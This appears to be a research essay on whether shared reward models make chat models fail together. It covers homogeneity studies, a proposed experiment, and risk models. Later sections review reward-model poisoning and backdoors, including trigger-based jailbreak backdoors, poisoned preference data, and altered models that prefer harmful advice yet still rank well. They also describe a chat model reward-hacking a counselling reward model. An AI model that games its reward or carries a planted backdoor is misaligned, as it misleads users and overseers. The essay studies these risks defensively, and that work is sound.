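Reward models have the most influence on prompts whose answers no program can check. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations, from more than 70 models. They measured the similarity of the answers with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases.

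Random pairs are a poor baseline because two answers to the same prompt share a topic even when they say different things about it. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the original paper's main threshold for convergence. The original same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some real similarity therefore remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

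*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking for single words. It gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt, while 31% of people in an older psychology study named it first. Across 20 comparable categories, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's first answers.

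These experiments show that chat models draw on the same narrow range of answers. Giving the same good answer, such as "oak", is a failure only if the user needed something else. The experiments don't establish whether the models also fail on the same prompts.

### Copies of one model after DPO

The best evidence that preference optimization has a large effect comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and offered one true and one false answer to each. Several copies of the same model answered 50 questions per trial, and the researchers calculated how strongly the copies' errors correlated. They repeated this with checkpoints from before and after DPO:

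| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The Tülu results are more informative because the Princeton model was barely better than guessing before DPO. Better accuracy probably doesn't explain the smaller Tülu model's jump in correlation at DPO, since its accuracy rose by only about two points. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised that model's correlation only to 0.83, an increase within the margin of error.

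The agents were copies of one model, so the experiment shows that a policy becomes more repetitive after DPO, not that different developers' models converge. Begin and colleagues also didn't compare different sources of preferences, so DPO on any reasonable preference data might have had the same effect.

Errors in finished models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM) correlated at 0.40 between families and 0.68 between copies of the same model. By the formula for the effective number of independent forecasters, ten forecasters from different families would count as 2.2, and ten copies of one model would count as 1.4. We can't tell how much of the 0.40 correlation preference optimization caused without results for the four models beforehand.

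There is a link between the two kinds of correlation. Suppose each model has a certain probability of getting each question wrong, and every answer is an independent draw. Let $\rho_A$ be the error correlation between copies of model A, $\rho_B$ the same for model B, and $r$ the correlation between the two models' error probabilities across questions. The errors of one copy of A and one copy of B then correlate at

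$$\rho_{AB} = r\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and DPO raises both $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ from 0.56 to 0.80, the correlation between the two models rises from 0.28 to 0.40. The correlation rises because each model answers more consistently, so less random variation hides the similarity between their error probabilities, which is unchanged. Users would see more joint failures even if the two developers had used unrelated reward models. Testing for an effect of sharing therefore requires measuring $r$ as well as the raw correlation. For the four finished families, the published averages imply an $r$ of about 0.59.

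The size of DPO's effect also depends on the measure. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled free-text answers to TruthfulQA questions and measured the share of questions for which all of a model's answers had similar wording. In the Zephyr pipeline, this share rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after DPO. For Tülu 3, it was only 0.5% after DPO and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 therefore repeats itself much less often when writing its own answers than when choosing between two options.

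Earlier work by Wu and colleagues (2024) on what they called generative monoculture also suggests that preference training reduces variety. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data, and changing the prompt or the sampling settings didn't fix this. The loss of variety was worse in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That work, too, compared a model with itself and not with other developers' models.

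### Convergence before any preference training

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about open-ended answers. They used the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and sampled 50 answers to each from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3. After instruction tuning, a model's answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The ranking of requests by how similar their answers were also hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next.

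An average of 0.7 isn't remarkable, because answers with different ideas score about the same in the test by Schaeffer and colleagues. Fortier and colleagues also ran other experiments that don't depend on that number. They asked base models to complete metaphors, and Llama 3.1 8B gave varied answers when the prompt was plain. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", it compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. The base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 most often compared time to a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

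None of the three base models had gone through preference optimization, but preferences can still reach a base model indirectly. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Qwen's developers used earlier chat models to filter and partly write the pretraining data for Qwen2.5.

Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach a base model new metaphors during instruction tuning. A single example of an already popular comparison made the model use that comparison much more often. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, but repeating it five to seven times did. If preference optimization works in a similar way, a reward model would more easily spread mistakes that the starting models already tend to make than new ones. But most of this evidence concerns similarity within one model, and all of it concerns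 creative answers, not failures.

Two studies compared models with one another at each stage of training, and they disagree about when most of the convergence happens. Parikh counted how often an Olmo 3.1 32B model gave the most common answer among the 105 models. The share was 23% for the base model, 54% after instruction tuning, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3 8B, it rose from 5% to 22% at instruction tuning and then fell slightly. Some of the increase at instruction tuning probably comes from learning to answer questions at all.

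Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that DPO had a larger effect. They compared longer answers from corresponding checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, using an embedding distance that is zero for identical meanings. The distance was 0.252 after instruction tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, so DPO reduced it by about a third. The models' wording and individual sentences also became more alike, but their use of headings and of stock openings and closings diverged.

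This is the most direct evidence that preference optimization brings different models closer together. One-word answers may not show the effect because most of what DPO can change appears only in longer responses. But the Allen Institute for AI built both pipelines, and Qiu and colleagues didn't vary the source of the preferences, so the drop could come from a shared source or from any training that favours complete, helpful answers.

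*Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* measured, at successive stages of training, how often a model abandoned an answer it knew when the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a suggested wrong answer. The largest change was a rise from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning. Two models that each failed at the higher rate would both fail on about a third of the questions even if their failures were independent. A failure can therefore become common to many chat models even if they don't share a reward model and their failures are uncorrelated.

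How much diversity each stage of post-training removes may depend on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same kinds of training with different data. The Think version, whose instruction data came from two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during instruction tuning and another 4% during DPO. The Instruct version lost 38% and then 23%. The comparison isn't entirely clean because Instruct's tuning started from a Think checkpoint.

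Less diverse answers aren't always worse for users. Karouzos and colleagues found that on one programming test, only 38% of the drop in diversity remained when they looked at correct answers alone. The rest came from the model giving fewer wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained. Models may therefore become more similar after preference optimization partly because more of them are right.

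### What else the models have in common

A shared reward model has at least four rivals as an explanation for joint failures, and each leads to a different prediction:

| Main cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| The same public web text | Unrelated base models make the same errors before any later training |
| Answers from the same teacher models | Different base models become alike during instruction tuning |
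| The same base model | Chat models built on it err alike, whichever reward model their developers used |
| The same preference data | Two reward models trained on it have nearly the same effect as one |
| The same reward model | Chat models that share its checkpoint become more alike during preference optimization, mainly on prompts where it misorders answers |

The matching metaphors from three base models fit the first explanation. But models don't simply repeat the most frequent words on the web. Parikh found that, among the answers the models gave, their favourite was also the most frequent word on the web in only 14 of 96 categories.

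Teacher models may explain one case of shared answers. When Parikh told the 105 models to pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never gave that word in 199 attempts, but after instruction tuning it did so 14% of the time. In part of the instruction data, a simulated tool for choosing random words returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation, not a proven cause. DPO then reduced the share to 7% and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%, so the later stages moved this model away from the popular answer.

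A common base model doesn't guarantee similar answers either. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 both descend from the V3 base model, and v3.2 had no separate pretraining run. Their favourite answers still differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories, so later training can make related models answer very differently.

The effect of a shared reward model is hardest to separate from that of shared preference data. Malik and colleagues report that Tülu 3 8B scored an average of 60.3 after DPO, which uses no separate reward model. Policies trained by reinforcement learning with their nine matched reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The choice of reward model, or the lack of one, evidently made little difference to average quality, but models with equal averages can fail on different prompts. The two reward models that preferred "Love" and "Freedom" were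 also trained on the same preference data, so their base models must have contributed to those preferences.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To measure the effect of sharing a reward model, researchers would need to train several base models with each of several reward models. Three base models, four reward models and two random seeds would make 24 training runs. Every base model would go through the same instruction tuning, and every run would use the same prompts for preference optimization. The researchers would then give all 24 chat models the same test and record how often each one failed each prompt.

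Using the same beta in every run wouldn't hold optimization pressure fixed, because reward models score on different scales. The researchers would have to put the scores on a common scale and compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence from their starting points. Mixing tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) is also complicated, so Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer as their policy. Having the reward models rank finished answers for DPO would avoid this problem, because they would need only the text.

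The log-odds that a given chat model fails a prompt can then be written as a sum:

$$\text{log-odds of failure} = P + B + R + I + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the part common to all the models, including the prompt's difficulty. $B$ depends on the base model and $R$ on the reward model. $I$ is the extra effect of a particular pairing of base and reward model, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between random seeds. All five vary from prompt to prompt. If they vary independently and we measure each variance as a share of the total, the expected correlation between two chat models is the sum of the shares for the terms they have in common.

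The table shows three invented results. In each, $P$ accounts for 40% of the variance and the random seed for 20%. The remaining 40% comes mostly from the base model in one result, the reward model in another, and the combination of the two in the third.

| The two chat models share | Correlation | Mostly base model | Mostly reward model | Mostly combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $P$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
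| Only the reward model | $P + R$ | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Only the base model | $P + B$ | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both, with different seeds | $P + B + R + I$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The effect of sharing a reward model is the difference between the first two rows, which is 0.25 if the reward model matters most and 0.05 otherwise. Hard prompts raise the values in both rows equally, so they don't distort the difference.

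If the reward model's share were large, developers could reduce joint failures by choosing different reward models, and it would be worth finding out how concentrated their choices are. If the base model's share were much larger, changing reward models would help users little, and they would gain more from chat models built on different base models. A large combination effect would mean that the same reward model harms some chat models and not others. Razin and colleagues prove that two policies can learn from one reward model at very different speeds, which gives some reason to expect this.

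A large common part could come from difficult prompts, web text, or mistakes that all four reward models make. Testing the chat models before preference optimization as well would help separate these causes, since a common part that grew during that stage couldn't come from the prompts alone. The experiment should also include two reward models trained on the same preference data. If chat models trained with different members of this pair failed as similarly as chat models trained with the same reward model checkpoint, the data would be the component that matters.

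Repeating the runs with stronger optimization, meaning a smaller beta, would provide another check. According to the formula for how errors pass from rewards to policies, the reward model's share should grow as beta shrinks. The extra joint failures should also occur mainly on prompts where the shared reward model prefers the wrong answer. If they were spread evenly over all prompts, a general effect of preference optimization would be a more likely explanation.

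The number of reward models limits what such an experiment can show. The design with 24 runs would include 48 pairs of chat models that share only a reward model, but those pairs would cover only four reward models. Thousands more test prompts would make the estimates for those four more precise but wouldn't show whether a fifth would behave similarly.

### How close published experiments have come

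*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) has the nearest published design for comparing failures. It trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three random seeds. It tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when the same facts are worded differently. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The pattern also held for Llama 2 and Mistral models that others had tuned.

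Their clustering scores imply that the base model accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in the models' biases and the instruction data for roughly 13%. A random division of the models would account for about 9%. The base model mattered more, but most of the variation came from neither factor alone. OLMo and T5 have different architectures, which may have made the base model seem more important than it would be for two typical chat models. The experiment included no reward models.

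Malik and colleagues varied the reward model 17 times but used only one starting policy, so we can't tell from their results whether two different base models would pick up the same errors from a shared reward model. Razin and colleagues did train several small policies with each of four reward models, as a test of this question requires, but they reported average rewards rather than which prompts each policy failed. Testing policies trained this way on the same prompts would give a first estimate of how much the reward model contributes to shared failures, at least for small models.

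The SimPO project offers an easier but less controlled comparison. It covers three of the four combinations of base model and reward model: Llama 3 with PairRM's labels, Llama 3 with ArmoRM's labels, and Gemma 2 with ArmoRM's labels. If ArmoRM's errors made a large difference, the Gemma model should share more failures with the ArmoRM-trained Llama model than with the PairRM-trained one. The ArmoRM-trained Llama model is also the better of the two, so the comparison would have to account for the tendency of more accurate models to make the same mistakes.

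## What happens when a shared reward model is faulty or poisoned

Nobody has measured how much an ordinary shared reward model adds to the failures that chat models have in common. A serious fault is easier to reason about, because every developer who trains on the checkpoint is exposed to it. Such a fault is a common shock, an event that hits many parties at once. Sharing a checkpoint doesn't change how many developers have a faulty reward model on average, but it makes accidents less frequent and means that each one affects more developers.

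### Twenty developers and one fault

Suppose twenty developers each face a 5% chance that their reward model has a serious fault. On average, one of them has a faulty reward model, whether they all build their own or all download the same one. If they build their own and the faults are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one developer is affected, but only about a one in a hundred million chance that ten or more are. If they all use the same reward model, there is a 95% chance that none are affected and a 5% chance that all twenty are.

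If the harm were proportional to the number of faulty chat models, both arrangements would be equally bad. But users of a faulty chat model can switch to a sound one only if there is one, so the harm probably grows faster than that. Suppose it grows with the square of the number of developers with the fault, $X$. With independent reward models, $X$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95, so the expected harm is

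$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 0.95 + 1^2 = 1.95$$

With a shared checkpoint, the expected harm is 0.05 × 20² = 20. To break even, the shared checkpoint would need a fault probability of 1.95/400, or about 0.49%, making it about ten times as reliable as a private one. The break-even point depends heavily on how fast harm grows. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, the shared checkpoint would have to be only about 3.3 times as reliable.

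Real developers are somewhere between these extremes. If $N$ developers use checkpoints that each have a fault with probability $p$, independently of one another, the expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = N^2\left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of checkpoints, the measure of concentration calculated from the checkpoints' shares. For twenty developers and a 5% fault probability, this gives:

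| How the developers choose | Effective number of checkpoints | Chance that ten or more have a fault | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each builds its own | 20 | 0.000001% | 1.95 |
| Five checkpoints with 10, 4, 2, 2 and 2 users | 3.1 | 5% | 7.1 |
| Two checkpoints with 10 users each | 2 | 9.75% | 10.5 |
| One checkpoint | 1 | 5% | 20 |

Splitting the twenty developers between two checkpoints nearly halves the expected harm and cuts the chance that all twenty chat models are faulty from 5% to 0.25%. But the chance that at least half of them are faulty almost doubles, because a fault in either checkpoint is enough. Two checkpoints would therefore be worse than one if ten faulty chat models were already a disaster.

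Private reward models can also share a fault, for example if their developers all train on the same flawed preference data. Suppose each developer's total risk is still 5%, but this includes a 1% chance of a data fault that affects all twenty. The expected harm with private reward models then rises from 1.95 to 5.4, and a shared checkpoint needs to be only about 3.7 times as reliable to break even.

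Another assumption of the model is that every policy trained on a faulty reward model picks up the fault. If each policy independently had only a 50% chance of doing so, the shared checkpoint would have to be about seven times as reliable, rather than ten times.

### Accidents and attacks

An accidental fault is no more likely in a checkpoint just because many developers use it, but an attacker can choose a widely used checkpoint as the target. Suppose an attacker can tamper with one reward model and is equally likely to succeed with any of them. A successful attack reaches one chat model if every developer has its own reward model, and ten if ten developers share a checkpoint. If harm grows with the square of the number of chat models reached, the attack on the shared checkpoint does a hundred times as much harm. Sharing therefore raises even the average number of developers affected by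 attacks, but not the average number affected by accidents.

A checkpoint's popularity also affects whether anyone attacks it. Suppose an attack is worthwhile only if it compromises more than five chat models. An attacker would then ignore a private reward model used for one chat model but might target a checkpoint used for ten. The fault probability in the model would therefore rise with the checkpoint's share, though publishers might guard popular checkpoints better, which would lower it.

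Attackers could add misleading examples to the preference data a publisher trains on, or publish an altered copy of a finished reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) warns that poisoned reward models could spread through public repositories to developers unaware of the fault. The evidence on how much damage this would do comes from laboratory experiments.

### From poisoned preferences to a poisoned policy

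A small amount of bad data can corrupt a reward model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who wanted a chat model to obey harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. Altering 0.5% of the preference pairs reduced how often the reward model preferred the safer answer when the trigger was present, from 73% of pairs to about 42%. Without the trigger, its accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than the clean reward model's, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

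The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr trained Llama 2 models by reinforcement learning against the poisoned reward models, the backdoor clearly appeared only if about 5% of the data was poisoned. They thought poisoning that much data might be impractical for a real attacker, but training for longer lowered the threshold.

Their experiments also used the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy, so the policy encountered the trigger during training. Developers who download a reward model normally use their own prompts, which are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the policy would get ordinary rewards and learn nothing about it. For a shared checkpoint, a fault that affects common prompts is probably more dangerous than a trigger.

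In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned a reward model's training data to make a chat model praise or criticize a particular company or group, without using a trigger. Poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data made the reward model prefer the answers the attacker wanted to the original good ones in 80–95% of comparisons, while its accuracy on clean data hardly changed. They then trained the chat model for three rounds on the best of 32 sampled answers. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. In ten of the twelve cases where the goal was praise, the chat model ended up praising the target in response to nearly every prompt.

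But Baumgärtner and colleagues had also poisoned the policy's instruction data. They estimated from their results that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean policy already mentioned the target the way the attacker wanted in more than about 5% of its answers. This fits the general rule that training can't reward an answer the policy never writes.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* by poisoning the instruction data and the reward model separately and together. Poisoning only the reward model had almost no effect on the policy, even with 5% of the preference pairs altered. When they also poisoned the instruction data, the attack worked on the larger models they tested but not on the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. The same faulty reward model could therefore be nearly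 harmless to one developer and dangerous to another, depending on their instruction data.

DPO was more vulnerable. In the smallest model, altering 2% of the pairs made the attack succeed every time, even with clean instruction data. Most of the known developers who share a reward model use it to score or rank finished answers, often to make pairs for DPO or a similar method. They may therefore have less protection than the reinforcement learning results suggest. But Sanderson and colleagues altered the labels directly, whereas a poisoned reward model would produce such labels only for prompts that trigger its fault.

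They also describe GRPO as essentially immune to poisoned preferences, but they assume a program checks the answers instead of a reward model. That protection disappears when a developer uses GRPO with a downloaded reward model, as Rufus-Air's developers did.

### A reward model that prefers harm and still ranks well

Puri and Prakash altered finished reward models instead of their training data. They briefly trained two leading Skywork models further on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or personal finance, with harmful advice labelled as the better answer. They then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs covering eight areas of everyday advice, including law, careers and home repairs. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed just by recognizing one writer's style.

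The preference for harm spread well beyond the subject of the extra training:

| Reward model | Prefers harmful advice in the seven other areas | RewardBench 2 score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, unmodified | 0% | 83.8 | 96.3 |
| Llama-based, after harmful financial advice | 97% | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama-based, after harmful medical advice | 86% | 78.5 | 85.3 |
| Qwen-based, unmodified | 0% | 77.9 | 94.0 |

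The Qwen-based reward model was just as easy to alter. It preferred the harmful answer in 92% of all test pairs after the medical training and in 96% after the financial training. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based model to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers. It then chose harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs, so the extra training alone did some damage, but the harmful labels caused most of the change.

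The altered models did not prefer harmful answers in general. On pairs of answers to eight broad questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. Its safety score on RewardBench 2 also stayed fairly high. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, and both reward models come from the same company.

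Even so, the experiment shows a serious weakness in choosing reward models by leaderboard rank. Both altered versions of the Llama-based model lost only about 5 points and still outscored the unmodified Qwen-based model, which Rufus-Air's developers used. A developer who relied on rank to choose between either altered version and the Qwen-based model would pick the one that prefers harmful advice. A benchmark average dilutes a fault that affects only certain prompts, and misses it entirely if no test prompt triggers it.

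Leaderboards can also miss faults that nobody planted. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless text that the top reward model on RewardBench 2 scored above good answers.

A developer could use the same benchmark more effectively by running it on the downloaded file and comparing the result with the checkpoint's published score. A score of 79 where the publisher reports 84 would be a clear warning. This check wouldn't help if the publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the published score would come from the same faulty model.

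The extra training also reduced the spread of the scores. Before it, the Llama-based model scored sound advice about 37 points above harmful advice on average. Afterwards, it scored harmful advice only about 3 points higher. RewardBench 2 doesn't detect the smaller spread because it uses only the order of the scores. A smaller spread could reveal that someone had altered the model, but not that the change was harmful, since the politeness training also shrank the scores.

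Puri and Prakash did not train any chat model on the altered scores, so they say they have inferred, not demonstrated, the risk to developers who download reward models. The size of the risk would depend partly on how developers used the scores. By the formula for an optimal policy, a gap of 3 points at a beta of 1 adds 3 to the log-odds of harmful advice, while the original reward model would subtract 37. If developers used the altered model to label pairs for DPO, the small size of the gap would not matter, because the model would still mark the harmful answer as preferred in most pairs of this kind.

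A large shift in which of two answers a model favours may have little effect on what it writes, at least on questions far from the training data. Puri and Prakash also used DPO to train the chat model that the Llama-based reward model was built on, using the same harmful pairs. Afterwards, the chat model assigned a higher length-adjusted probability to the harmful answer in 67–71% of the test pairs, but it gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts at the eight broad questions.

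### The software monoculture

Computer security researchers were debating the risks of shared faults long before AI developers shared reward models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to society. Windows accounted for 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, and worms such as Slammer could spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. An industry association that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases published the report, but said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

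Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer helps if the first one breaks down by chance, but not if they run the same vulnerable software and an attack can reach both. Similarly, a choice of twenty chat models gives users little protection against a fault that all twenty got from one reward model.

A faulty reward model spreads differently from a computer worm, which copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. The reward model reaches a chat model only when a developer trains on its scores, so the damage grows with the number of developers who adopt it and spreads over weeks or months rather than minutes. This leaves much more time to warn people.

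Other security researchers thought the warning about monocultures was too simple. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reported on a workshop where experts considered the security risks of the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on its desktop computers. They thought that many break-ins exploited mistakes in how people had set up their computers, and that one standard configuration, prepared by experts, would prevent many of these. It would also make attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging, and attackers would turn to those flaws once they could no longer rely on the easier setup mistakes.

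The workshop's answer was to keep the monoculture and add automated diversity, which randomly changes low-level details of each copy of a program without changing what the program does. An attack that depends on those details then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination a very sensible defence.

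The first half of their argument applies well to reward models. Small teams can easily make mistakes when they train one, and a checkpoint made by specialists could spare them many of these. The second half doesn't apply. Automated diversity works because the attack exploits details unrelated to what the program is meant to compute. A reward model's error is in its scores, so any change that left all the scores the same would leave the error too.

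Bruce Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report, later criticized its argument. In *Software Monoculture*, he argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less skilled administrators. He added that two systems provide little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato in South America, and that variety helps an attacker who can get in through any part of a network. Likewise, someone who needs only one faulty chat model among the twenty developers will find it 64% of the time if the reward models are independent, but 5% of the time if the developers share a reward model.

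### Whether more users find faults sooner

The best argument for a shared component is that many people inspect it and its publisher has to fix each fault only once. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis turned shared inspection into a security method. Separate copies of the same program monitor for flaws and attacks, and a copy that detects one alerts the others. Uniformity helps here because a warning from one user applies to all of them.

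A calculation shows how much this could help with reward models. Suppose a fault is visible in one of every 1,000 answers, and each developer inspects 200 answers after training. One developer has an 18% chance of seeing the fault, while twenty developers together have a 98% chance. If they train one after another and the first to see the fault warns the rest, an average of only about five chat models are trained on the faulty checkpoint before the warning. The expected harm in the common-shock model falls from 20 to 2.5. The shared checkpoint then needs to be only about 1.3 times as reliable as a private one, instead of ten times.

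This is a strong reply, but it requires a lot of cooperation. The developer who finds the fault has to recognize that it came from the reward model and tell the others, who have to pay attention. If all twenty train at the same time, the warning comes too late. There is no warning at all if the fault appears only with a secret trigger, or if each developer assumes that another has checked. Hugging Face doesn't record which user downloads which model, so even a publisher who learns of a fault can't contact everyone who has the checkpoint.

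Automatic detection may help in some cases. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a classifier that examines a reward model's internal activity for signs that a small change in the input has reversed its preference. A related method, which corrects the scores without retraining the reward model, substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy. But the researchers developed these tools using examples of the manipulated inputs, which a developer facing an unknown fault doesn't have.

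### Why one repair isn't enough

Correcting a faulty reward model does not fix chat models already trained on its scores, because the effects are in their own weights. Each developer has to retrain its chat model and release a new version, and everyone who downloaded the old one has to replace it. If half of the developers retrained and half of their users switched, three quarters of all users would still have a faulty chat model. Datasets that the faulty reward model labelled would also keep the wrong labels until someone rescored the answers.

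Some developers may not know that the correction concerns them. A publisher can replace the files in an online repository without changing the model's name, so a developer who recorded only the name may not be able to tell which version it used. A developer who trained on a dataset that someone else labelled with the reward model may never have downloaded the model itself. Public documentation often omits these details, which also makes it hard for outsiders to trace the fault.

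Further training on sound preferences might remove a fault without starting again, but confirming that it has worked is difficult. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO or reinforcement learning reduced the success of a backdoor from poisoned instruction data to almost zero. Later training with poisoned preferences could bring it back in some models, so they concluded that clean training had deactivated the backdoor rather than removed it. A developer who relied on the same kind of test after a repair could be misled in the same way, although that backdoor didn't come from a reward model.

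The corrected reward model may also have new faults that chat models trained on it can exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' judgements. The reward kept rising, but the chat model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", and many contained several questions at once.

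Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 preference pairs to the original set of about 30,000. The new pairs marked replies as worse if they had any of 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. When they trained a chat model with the new reward model, the reward again kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The chat model had mostly learned different habits that earned high reward. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.48% before the repair and 78.61% after it, so test accuracy didn't reveal either set of weaknesses.

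This was one repair of one private reward model, and the original faults were accidental. If the result holds for popular checkpoints, a corrected version could give every developer who adopts it the same new weaknesses. Developers who upgraded at different times would have different weaknesses for a while.

Watching the chat model during training worked better in this experiment. Every few steps, a language model read a sample of its answers, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote penalties for them. Late in training, the average benchmark score was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without. The method can only respond to habits that have already appeared, and checking every answer takes extra computing power. But each developer can use it without waiting for the reward model's publisher to find and fix the fault.

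## Whether using several reward models makes failures more independent

If one reward model can put the same error into many chat models, an obvious remedy is to use several. When each developer uses a different reward model, each chat model is as error-prone as before, but they are less likely to all fail the same prompt. Developers could instead all use the same ensemble, a group of reward models that votes on answers or averages its members' scores. This makes each chat model better, but they all share the errors that remain.

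Suppose three reward models each misjudge 10% of prompts independently, and a chat model fails whenever the signal it learned from was wrong. A majority vote of the three is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong.

| Arrangement for three developers | A given chat model fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same reward model | 10% | 10% |
| Each uses a different one | 10% | 0.1% |
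| All use a majority vote of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Pooling is better for users who ask only one chat model, while spreading is better for those who try all three. Spreading leaves fewer people without a good answer than pooling only if more than about 73% of users try the other models when the first one fails. Both remedies help only to the extent that the reward models make different mistakes.

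### How different public reward models are

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer. The earlier figure of just over a quarter (27%) for the base model's share of the variance in rankings comes from this study, but from an analysis that considered only the base model. When the researchers added developer, size and leaderboard rank, rank accounted for nearly all of the base model's effect. Base model and rank are hard to separate in this sample, because three of the four Gemma-based models held ranks 2, 3 and 5, while the six Llama-based ones held ranks 10 to 20.

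The same ten models also ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. This means that two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order on average, while a reward model matched the human order on about 65%.

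If the reward models had disagreed with the human ranking independently, they would have agreed with each other on only about 54% of pairs. If the human ranking is treated as correct, the observed agreement implies an error correlation of about 0.5. The true correlation may be lower, because the website's visitors weren't a representative sample and this estimate counts every quirk in their ranking as a mistake shared by all ten models.

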